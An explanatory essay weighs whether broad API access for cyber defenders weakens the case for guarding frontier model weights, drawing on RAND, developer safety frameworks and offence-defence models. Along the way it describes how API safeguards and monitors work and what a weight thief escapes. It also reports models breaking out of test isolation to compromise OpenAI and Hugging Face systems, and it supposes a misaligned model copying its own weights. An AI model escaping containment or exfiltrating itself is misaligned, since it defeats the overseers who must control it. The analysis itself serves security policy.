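# Does wide API access for cyber defenders undercut the case for securing model weights?

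## Model weights, APIs and the case for guarding weights

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train AI models that can find security flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The companies keep the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on guarded servers. Outsiders, many of them professional cyber defenders, send requests to the models and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), without getting access to the weights. Protecting weights from a capable thief is expensive, and some argue that it is less worthwhile than it seems, because once defenders everywhere can use a model to find and fix their own flaws, a thief who copies the weights will find little left to attack. Others reply that a thief, unlike someone with an API account, can run the model without safeguards or monitoring, train it further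 for attacks, and use it before defenders have finished their repairs.

### What weights are and what a copy takes to run

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training shape how it behaves. Whatever the model has learned about memory errors in web browsers, for example, is stored in the weights, which someone can copy like any other file.

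The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. They still fit on a few ordinary hard drives, but cost far more to produce than to store. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also need data and engineering knowledge.

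A thief skips all of that but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan that determines how the weights fit together. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Companies find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many engineers have to know it and one of them could leave with it memorized. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

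The price per token comes from 2024 and somewhat understates what a thief would spend to run a stolen model. A model that hunts for flaws on its own for hours uses far more tokens than one that answers questions, and a very large model needs a server full of data-centre chips. The expense is a real obstacle for a lone criminal but modest for a state or a well-funded gang, and it is tiny compared with the cost of training.

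### One request through an API

Suppose a security engineer sends a model some source code and asks whether it contains a flaw and, if so, for a program that triggers it. Companies arrange their controls differently, but two OpenAI documents together cover the main parts: the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, and *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing one powerful model for release.

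An API request comes with a key that ties it to an account, so the developer knows which customer sent it. The developer may also have checked that customer's identity, both to trace misuse and to stop people it has banned from signing up again. Restrictions depend on the account's record. Vetted customers may face fewer, and accounts the developer rates as risky face more.

A classifier then checks the request. This is a separate program, often a smaller model, trained to recognise harmful tasks and attempts to trick the main model. It can block the request or pass it to a human reviewer.

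The request then reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain kinds of work. This refusal training is imperfect. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers put other layers around the model because some jailbreaks still get through, about one in twelve on this test set, which OpenAI chose itself.

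More classifiers run while the model writes its answer. Some check the text as it comes out. Others, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers and added with GPT-5.6, inspect the numbers the model computes internally. Any of them can trigger a block. OpenAI also monitors for unauthorised actions by the model itself, rather than the user. If this monitor is triggered during an API task, the task stops.

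The developer keeps a record of the exchange. Automated systems and human investigators can later search these records for patterns that aren't visible in any single message, such as a series of harmless-looking questions that together amount to an attack. If they find one, the developer can close the account, ban the organisation behind it and inform the police. It can also fix a weakness in its safeguards for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

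Very little of this travels with the weights.

| Control | Where it sits | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Developer's servers | Nothing |
| Classifier on requests | Separate program | Nothing |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | A copy, open to further training |
| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | Trained into the weights, triggered by the account's record | The trained behaviour, with no account to trigger it |
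| Classifiers on outputs and activations | Separate programs that run beside the model | Nothing |
| Logs and later investigation | Developer's records | Nothing |
| Bans, repairs and withdrawal | Developer's control of the service | Nothing |

An intruder could steal the classifiers along with the weights, but would have no reason to run them. That leaves refusal training, which is weak protection because refusals are encoded in the same weights as the skills they are meant to restrain, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's policy, bases its case for security on the possibility that a leak would let people remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model or deployed with it.

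The table overstates the difference in one respect, because it lists controls as designed and attackers sometimes get past them. The marginal value of theft is what an attacker could get from a stolen copy beyond what the same attacker could already get from an API or from a model that anyone may download. Most of the dispute is about how large that value is.

### Flaws, exploits and the patch gap

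The dispute also depends on a few terms from computer security. Suppose a program for viewing photographs reads each picture's width from the file and sets aside memory accordingly, without checking that the width is correct. This flaw is a vulnerability. A file with a false width might only crash the program. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Here, it would be a picture that gives an attacker control of the computer of anyone who opens it. Turning a crash into control can take much more skill than finding the flaw.

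A flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists, because defenders have had no days to apply one. Suppose the program's maintainers learn of a flaw on 1 March and publish corrected code on 10 March. The flaw is then an N-day, where N is the number of days since the fix came out. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Most users receive the update on 24 March, but an old computer in a hospital basement never does. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users. In this example, it lasts two weeks for most users and never ends for the hospital.

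OpenAI's tests of Astra involved both known and previously unknown flaws. The company had the model write exploits for 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported, and used them in a chain of exploits. OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. In a separate assessment led by experts, the model built an attack that began with a browser opening a web page and ended with commands running on the underlying machine.

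A defender with the same model could have found the two zero-days first and had them fixed. Access to a model helps less with the hospital computer, because someone still has to install the update.

### Why RAND treats theft as a separate danger

RAND based its report on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It limited the study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND considers misuse of a legitimate API important too, but sees it as a separate problem with different remedies.

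Model weights hold the result of the work that went into building a model, in a form that is ready to use. An attacker who cannot steal them and wants an equal model has to gather the chips, data and research know-how, and then pay for the training. Once an attacker has the weights, RAND judged, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". A developer can monitor customers who abuse its API and cut off their access in the middle of an attack, but it cannot do either to someone running a stolen copy.

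Theft is also permanent, since a company can close an account in minutes but has no comparable way to recall a stolen file. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irretrievably: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024, though neither was feared as a cyber weapon.

RAND also had a practical reason, which is that weights are easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. The file is big, so an unusual transfer stands out. Most people who use a model, even inside the company, need only its answers, so the developer can put the weights behind an interface that passes requests in and answers out and resists copying. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists more basic measures: encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices,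 and limiting access by role.

Wide API access for defenders is supposed to make the theft of model weights matter less, but it may also make theft somewhat easier. Customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all times, and RAND noted that this limits how far a company can isolate it. Defenders could not use a fully isolated model, even though it would be safer from thieves. Serving more defenders also tends to require more servers in more places, each with the weights loaded.

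To describe how much protection a model needs, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined five matching security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 is meant to counter the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 their top-priority operations. As Google interprets the scale, Level 3 adds measures to prevent anyone from reaching the weights alone, and Level 4 also isolates the weights and strengthens data centre security.

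RAND also acknowledged that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. Guarding weights is also less valuable when a public model is nearly as good as the secret one, so the case for it depends on how far open-weight models (those that anyone may download) trail behind secret ones.

### What the developers require

Of the three companies, only Google openly gives better defence as a reason to ask for less security. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. For such a model Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and round-the-clock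 incident response. Google grants that well-resourced states might want such a model. But it argues that higher security levels would slow innovation and are probably not warranted, because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft.

Google also recommends Level 2+ for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. It acknowledges that some of these threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could be very damaging. However, it argues that the poorly resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. It recommends Level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and Level 4 for models that could fully automate that research. In cyber, Google is in effect accepting a higher chance that a state steals the weights, and relying on defenders to limit the damage.

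This resembles the argument from API access, but Google refers to the potential of automated defence after a theft and does not rely on defenders already having the model. It does not estimate how quickly defenders would adapt or suggest that a company could do without serious security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes Level 2+ as raising the standard for misuse risks, so Google tightened its recommendation while keeping the argument against going further. Google calls its levels minimums and allows for exceptions, including when other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security, since extra protection then achieves little.

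OpenAI treats defence as an addition to security. Its framework, last updated in April 2025, concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

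OpenAI requires these security controls for a High model: layered barriers, access only for staff who need it, strong authentication, constant monitoring and outside audits. The same list of duties includes helping to improve cyber-defence policies and tools, but OpenAI does not offer that help in exchange for lighter controls. OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

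OpenAI does not tie its controls to RAND's levels, so a reader cannot tell which attackers the controls are supposed to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, makes the broader complaint that OpenAI set no level of assurance for its safeguards, so there is little to hold the company to.

The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards or security controls for a Critical model. Instead, OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. That commitment became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. At about the same time, OpenAI was dealing with a security incident caused by its own testing. During internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models had broken out of their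 isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its defences. It began running untrusted code in stronger isolation, cutting risky workloads off from the internet, and testing the barriers continuously. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists among these defences the encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

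Most of these steps are meant to stop a model from escaping. They also give some protection against theft, because a network that a model cannot easily leave is harder to smuggle a file out of, but checkpoint encryption is the measure aimed most directly at theft. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. Such protection is still needed, because by November OpenAI had rated both of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cyber, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

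In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It urged governments to use the window to get advanced AI into defenders' hands, and to require developers to secure the systems they control. If the advantage is temporary, a theft of model weights that ends it early does more harm, so OpenAI's case for helping defenders is also a reason to guard the weights while the window is open.

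Anthropic has no cyber capability threshold that could trigger security measures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) matches protections to four categories of dangerous capability. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. For help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's Level 4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own security plans are in a separate roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

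In the weapons and research rows, Anthropic names two routes to catastrophe, use of the product and theft of the weights. It expects a developer to make a strong case about both, so good control of an API would not excuse weak protection of the weights.

The missing row matters less for a general-purpose model, because all its capabilities are in the same weights. A company that guards those weights because the model is too capable in biology also guards the model's hacking capabilities. The omission would matter more for a specialised model that was good at finding and exploiting flaws but poor at biology and research. If stolen, such a model could be dangerous without reaching either of the thresholds at which Anthropic recommends Level 4.

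## The argument that defenders' access makes theft add little

Someone can accept that a thief escapes every control on the developer's servers and still doubt that the theft would matter much for cyber security. A model that writes exploits needs flaws to exploit, and each flaw that defenders repair leaves the thief with one fewer. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Defenders can use the same model through an API, or another model that is just as good.
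2. They find the flaws that a thief would find, and they find them first.
3. Their fixes reach users before the thief can exploit the flaws.
4. The thief has no better use for the model, meaning no kind of attack that a stolen copy makes possible and that repairs fail to stop.

If all four premises are true, stolen weights add little to what an attacker could already do. If one is false, the others don't make up for it. API access doesn't protect an organisation that never uses it to search for flaws, and finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital computer that never gets the update. Premise 4 also has to hold for many uses of the weights, since a thief can train the model further or use it for attacks that involve no software flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password.

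A careful advocate would defend a weaker version of the argument, which is the one worth testing. On this version, the premises are mostly true for the most important software, so theft adds less than it once did.

Writers who defend parts of the argument have mostly been addressing a different question, how widely developers should release powerful models. Much of the debate concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners to look for software flaws. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in the security industry to argue that attackers already get into most networks they choose and aren't short of zero-days. If a lack of new flaws were holding attackers back, Saxe reasons, AI tools would already have caused a visible surge in breaches. Saxe concludes that defenders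 have more to gain from AI than attackers do, and that developers should open their models to as many defenders as possible.

That inference is weaker for a thief with a model like Mythos, because few attackers could have had one when Saxe wrote. Saxe also says that every organisation has a large backlog of known security problems and time for only the most obvious, which counts against premise 3.

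Nathan Lambert's case in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is also about release. He argues that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos would help the best attackers without arming everyone, partly because few people could afford to run it, and that organisations might fine-tune such a model to harden their own software. But a theft, unlike an open release, gives the weights only to the thief and not to defenders. Anyone able to rob a well-guarded AI company probably also has more money for chips than the average person who downloads a model.

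### Defenders' advantages in code and computing power

The best support for premise 2 is that defenders can see their own source code (the human-readable text of a program) and attackers often can't. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security startup XBOW called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits". Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* compares more than 1,000 simulated attacks that the company's AI agents ran for customers. Simulated attacks with access to the source code found seven times as many serious flaws as those with limited access, and needed 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31.

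Aikido sells these tests and benefits when customers share their code. Customers who share it may also differ from those who don't, so access to the code probably doesn't explain all of the sevenfold gap. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a bank searching its own payment system has a real advantage over an outsider with the same model.

For open-source software, which includes much of what runs the internet, that advantage disappears because the thief can read the code too. Openness may still help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that public code favours defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity prompts programmers to fix them.

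Defenders can also draw on more computing power. Lambert guessed that Mythos has about twice as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. He estimated that serving an 8-trillion-parameter model would take on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might run slowly. He warned readers not to treat these figures as established.

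A rough calculation supports the estimate. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 chips would just hold them, with no room left for the model's working memory. A thief could compress the weights to use fewer chips, with some loss of quality. The price works out to a little over $4 per chip per hour, which is plausible for rented hardware. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At the same ratio, a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 180 accelerators, so Lambert's figure may be low.

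A thief also needs the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working on long tasks. Lambert thinks Mythos probably depends on innovations in this software, which would not come with the weights.

Defenders as a group, by contrast, use the data centres of the developer and its cloud partners. Banerjee makes a related argument in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not profitably sell public access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete on price.

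But an attacker doesn't have to search everything. Corgea, a code-scanning company, quotes Anthropic's account of running Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and found a critical flaw and several dozen other problems. At Lambert's rate, that money pays for two days on the thief's cluster. An attack on a network can cost even less. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that a simulated intrusion using 100 million tokens costs about $85 at the advertised price of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

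The collective advantage also does not reach every defender. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable's account of more than 500 hours of testing, estimates that using the model as a continuous scanner could cost $500,000 a year per employee. A large software company might pay that for a few critical products, but a hospital would not. Limited computing power would therefore stop a thief from searching all the world's software, but would be a much smaller obstacle to attacking a few chosen targets.

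### The marginal value of theft

How much an attacker gains by stealing the weights depends on what defenders have repaired and on what the attacker could have done without the theft. The following example uses invented numbers to help separate these two effects.

Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws that a model of this class could find. Defenders with API access find 600 of them and publish fixes, but a quarter of those fixes, 150, are not yet installed. That leaves 550 flaws unpatched, including 400 that defenders haven't found.

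An attacker with the stolen weights can exploit 50% of the 400 unfound flaws, compared with 10% without them, so the theft adds 160 exploitable flaws. For the 150 flaws that have been fixed but whose fixes are uninstalled, the rates are 80% and 30%, because a published fix makes the attacker's work easier with or without the weights. The theft adds 75 of these, for a total of 235. If defenders had no access and found none of the 1,000 flaws, theft would add 400.

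Suppose attackers get better tools from another source, perhaps an open-weight model, so that without stealing the weights they can exploit 45% of the unfound flaws and 75% of those whose patches haven't been installed. Theft then lets them exploit only 27.5 more flaws.

| Defenders' access | Attackers' alternatives | Exploitable without theft | Exploitable with theft | Added by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
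| None | Weak | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Wide | Weak | 85 | 320 | 235 |
| None | Strong | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Wide | Strong | 292.5 | 320 | 27.5 |

Defenders' access reduces the gain from theft by about two-fifths. The gain nearly disappears when attackers have good alternatives, whether or not defenders have access. In the last row, it falls because the attacker no longer needs to steal anything, as the number of flaws exploitable without theft has more than tripled, from 85 to 292.5. A low marginal value of theft is a reason to spend less on guarding weights, but it can also be a sign that the world has become more dangerous.

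The assumed 50% is too high if the thief's copy tends to miss the same flaws that defenders' copies missed, or if the thief is short of chips. At 25%, theft would add 135 instead of 235. The example also counts all flaws equally, although one in a popular web browser can do more harm than a hundred in obscure programs.

In a model for comparing ways of releasing AI, Commey assumes that attackers without access find a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. Access to the original is worth q to an attacker who has no substitute, and nothing to one who already has an adequate substitute. The expected gain from access after t years is therefore q × e^(−λt), which is q multiplied by the chance that the attacker has not yet found a substitute. With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, the expected gain is 39% of q after one year and 15% after two.

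The formula supports the argument against guarding weights, but Commey counts theft among the ways of getting a substitute, along with independent development, copying a model's behaviour from its outputs, and foreign releases. The argument that security is pointless because attackers will soon have an equivalent model is circular unless it excludes the theft that security would prevent.

### How much searching is enough

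For premise 2 to hold, defenders have to find a large share of the flaws, and finding a large number may not be enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a simple formula for this. Let N be the number of flaws in the software, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If neither side can find more than N, and the two search independently, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

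A × (N − D) / N

The attacker's zero-days equal the flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. In the invented example, N is 1,000 and D is 600, so the defender missed 40%. A theft that raises A from 100 to 500 therefore raises the attacker's zero-days from 40 to 200, an increase of 160.

The formula also shows that when both sides improve together, the attacker's supply of zero-days first rises and then falls. If each side finds 100 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker ends up with 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, and if each finds 900, the attacker has 90 again. At first, extra searching mostly leads the two sides to different flaws, which helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found most of the flaws, and further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling,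 and they find the same pattern in a model of armies attacking a defended border.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla raised an older objection that applies to the early part of that curve, where defenders have found few of the flaws. He argued that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defenders' searches barely reduce the attacker's supply. In the formula, defenders who find 5% of the flaws reduce the value of theft by only 5%. The argument from access therefore holds only if AI has expanded searching so much that defenders now find most of the flaws.

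Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks that this has begun to happen. Skilled labour was scarce, so people used to examine only scattered parts of the world's software, and nobody had seriously searched many of the programs that partners gave to Mythos. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If that is right, a thief searching the same code would find only about a quarter of those flaws left. The estimate doesn't apply to the much larger amount of software that nobody has yet examined with such a model.

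But defenders might never come close to finding every vulnerability. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models the rate of discovery as a power law, c × t^(−k), where t is the time spent searching, c sets how fast discoveries come at first, and k sets how quickly the rate falls.

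When k is above 1, the total number of finds has a limit. Lohn and Jackson use a k of 3 for fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs until something breaks. With that value, a search makes 99% of its finds between the first unit of time, where the count starts, and the tenth. A faster tool of this kind helps defenders, who can run it until it finds almost nothing new before they release the software.

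For groups of people working separately, k is about 0.4, and the total number of flaws found has no mathematical limit. Ten times as much searching yields about four times as many flaws. If AI searches are more like those of people, defenders can keep finding flaws for years and there will still be some left for a thief to find. Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools that keep finding flaws in this way could do more harm than good.

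Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also leaves out new code. New code brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching. Chauvin expects developers to start scanning software before they ship it, which would reduce the number of new flaws that get released.

Finally, access helps only if defenders act on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations slow to adopt new technology, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defence. An API account at a company with no staff to use it leaves D at zero. Even a company that searches well for flaws may be slow to patch them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers gather around a flaw for as long as it stays open. It treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks and concludes that defenders need to improve both.

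### Published fixes and the race to install them

Premise 3 faces a problem that gets worse as defenders get better at finding flaws. Chauvin notes that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so each old flaw that defenders fix in software already in use puts users who don't update at once in immediate danger. Wide access for defenders produces many such fixes.

In the invented example, stolen weights give the thief an advantage of 40 percentage points on a flaw that defenders haven't found and 50 points on one with a published fix that nobody has installed. An uninstalled fix therefore makes the theft slightly more valuable. Defenders' work would raise the value of theft overall if more than 80% of the 600 fixes stayed uninstalled. Attackers without the weights would have more flaws to exploit than before the defenders started if more than a third of the fixes stayed uninstalled.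 Real cases are less extreme because most fixes reach some users quickly, which leaves fewer machines with the flaw.

A well-managed disclosure reduces the danger but doesn't end it. In November 2021 a researcher privately told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Apache announced it about two weeks later with a fix ready. Lohn and Jackson credit this head start, and security teams who worked around the clock, with preventing the worst of the damage people had feared. But four months later, vulnerable systems were still widespread on the internet.

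Their data, which predates the current generation of AI, shows that most of the delay comes from installing fixes rather than writing them. About 80% of flaws had a fix on the day they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. After 100 days, only about half of all computers had fixes for half of all flaws. In their model, removing the time it takes to write fixes lowered the peak share of exposed computers by about 13%. Installing fixes five times faster lowered it by about 25% and made a much bigger difference by day 100.

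Lohn and Jackson also tested a case close to the one the argument describes, in which both sides have excellent AI. They assumed that attackers could instantly write exploits and defenders could instantly write fixes. After 100 days, 30% more systems were exposed than with the technology of the time. Defenders still had to test and install their fixes.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar result with more recent models. In their game, an AI company decides when to release a new model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or fix one or more flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published fix. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks at the assumed rate.

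The average wait for each step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. By these figures, if both sides have Mythos, an attacker needs about seven weeks to have an exploit ready and a defender needs about ten to ship a fix. An attacker limited to Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve. Stealing Mythos would therefore let the typical attacker have an exploit ready before the defender ships a fix, rather than after.

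When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides of their game better and better models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o up to Mythos, attacks became more frequent and the defender's measured losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. Losses fell to 9.47 when the defender had Mythos and the attacker had Opus 4.6. A theft at the start of the period when only the defender had Mythos would have the same effect in the game as releasing it to everyone, so it would wipe out almost all of the benefit. This result contradicts the step from premise 1 to the conclusion, because it implies that defenders are protected by having a better model than attackers and gain little from having the same one.

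The probabilities in the game are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and work from published test results. The game also covers at most three flaws at a time and assumes that the attacker cares only about doing damage. The exact number of weeks therefore means little. The finding that the attacker finishes first is more reliable, because it depends mainly on the defender having more steps to complete, which is also why the attacker wins in Lohn and Jackson's model.

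Commey's model is more favourable to defenders if they move fast. Suppose that selected defenders get a model one year before everyone else. With Commey's illustrative average rates, 2.5 per year for defenders putting protection in place and 0.95 per year for attackers finding substitutes, defenders finish first about 70% of the time. If poor security also let attackers steal the model at an average rate of one per year (an invented figure), the chance would fall to about 56%. In another of Commey's examples, with slow defenders and fast attackers, the chance is only 11%, and extending the head start indefinitely would hardly raise it.

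Attackers are also limited, at least for now. Chauvin compares the roughly 4,000 flaws rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 that the American cyber security agency CISA added to its list of flaws under active attack, and attributes most of the difference to attackers' lack of time. A stolen model that writes exploits could save them time, making many published flaws they once ignored worth using.

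### Uses of stolen weights that repairs don't affect

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, even within cyber security. Much of an attack happens after the first break-in, when someone explores the network, looks for passwords and decides what to steal. Chauvin expects AI to strongly favour attackers at this stage, and thinks the problem may last long after exploitable flaws become scarce. Small organisations with weak defences have been safe partly because they weren't worth an attacker's time, and a model that works unattended makes them more worthwhile to attack.

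Deceptive emails don't depend on unrepaired flaws either. In Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, an attacker with ordinary messages, which fool 3% of recipients, has a 28% chance of getting into an organisation unnoticed. Messages that fool 30% raise the chance sharply, but it falls back to 28% if automatic filters learn to catch a quarter of them. Defenders can use AI to build such filters, so access still helps them, but by improving detection rather than repair. CSET's later work concluded that whether AI will favour attack or defence depends on the kind of cyber operation.

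The argument hardly applies to weights stolen for purposes outside cyber security. Among the reasons Banerjee lists for stealing weights are removing a model's safeguards to help with biological weapons or mass surveillance, selling the model to another government, and using an unreleased model to speed up a rival's AI research. A misaligned model might also copy its own weights to computers where nobody is watching it. Finding and fixing software flaws might make some of these thefts harder, but it would not reduce what the thief gains from them.

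Having the same model may not help defenders much in these areas. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one. But attackers' alternatives do matter beyond cyber security. Banerjee thinks a government might pay $100 million or more for a stolen frontier model, but doubts it would be worth so much if open-weight models were only a few months behind.

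## Controlled tests of what API safeguards withhold

One reply to the argument from defenders' access is that stolen weights come without an API's safeguards. How much this matters depends on how much the safeguards withhold, which testers can measure by giving one model the same tasks with the safeguards on and off.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". But Fable 5 has extra safeguards to prevent it from writing exploits, which Mythos 5 will do for its vetted users.

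Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe checks every conversation by reading the numbers that Fable 5 computes internally. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, then answers the blocked request. Anthropic tells the user about the switch, which affected under 5% of sessions in its early data.

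The blocks cover a lot of ordinary security work. Anthropic wants them to stop requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and also everyday professional work, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network with permission. It also wants them to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks many lower-risk requests as a safety margin, but tries to allow routine defence such as installing patches and reading logs.

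These outer controls aren't part of the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic restricts to vetted partners. The stolen model would still refuse some requests. In Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time without the deployment safeguards, and Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time with them. For bluntly worded requests, most of the protection therefore comes from the weights. But a request for an exploit often reads the same whether it comes from a criminal or a professional, and Mythos 5 has to help the professional. In cyber security, Anthropic therefore relies much more on the outer controls, which wouldn't apply to a stolen copy.

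The split also weakens the first premise of the access argument, that defenders can use the same model as the thief. A hospital's security team with a Fable 5 account has access to the same weights, but can't use them to find the hardest flaws or build an exploit that proves a flaw is serious.

Anthropic has since narrowed this gap by giving defenders more of its models' ability to find flaws while still blocking their ability to exploit them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly, and that giving them only a finished patch or alert is much safer. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't prompt it to write an exploit. Anthropic kept the two-product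 split for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and loosened the public model's blocks to allow searches for flaws in source code.

### What the public doesn't get

Exploit writing also shows the largest difference between the two products. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley developed at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the fix for each. The model has 300 turns to get as far as it can. Automatic checks test for 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes inside V8.

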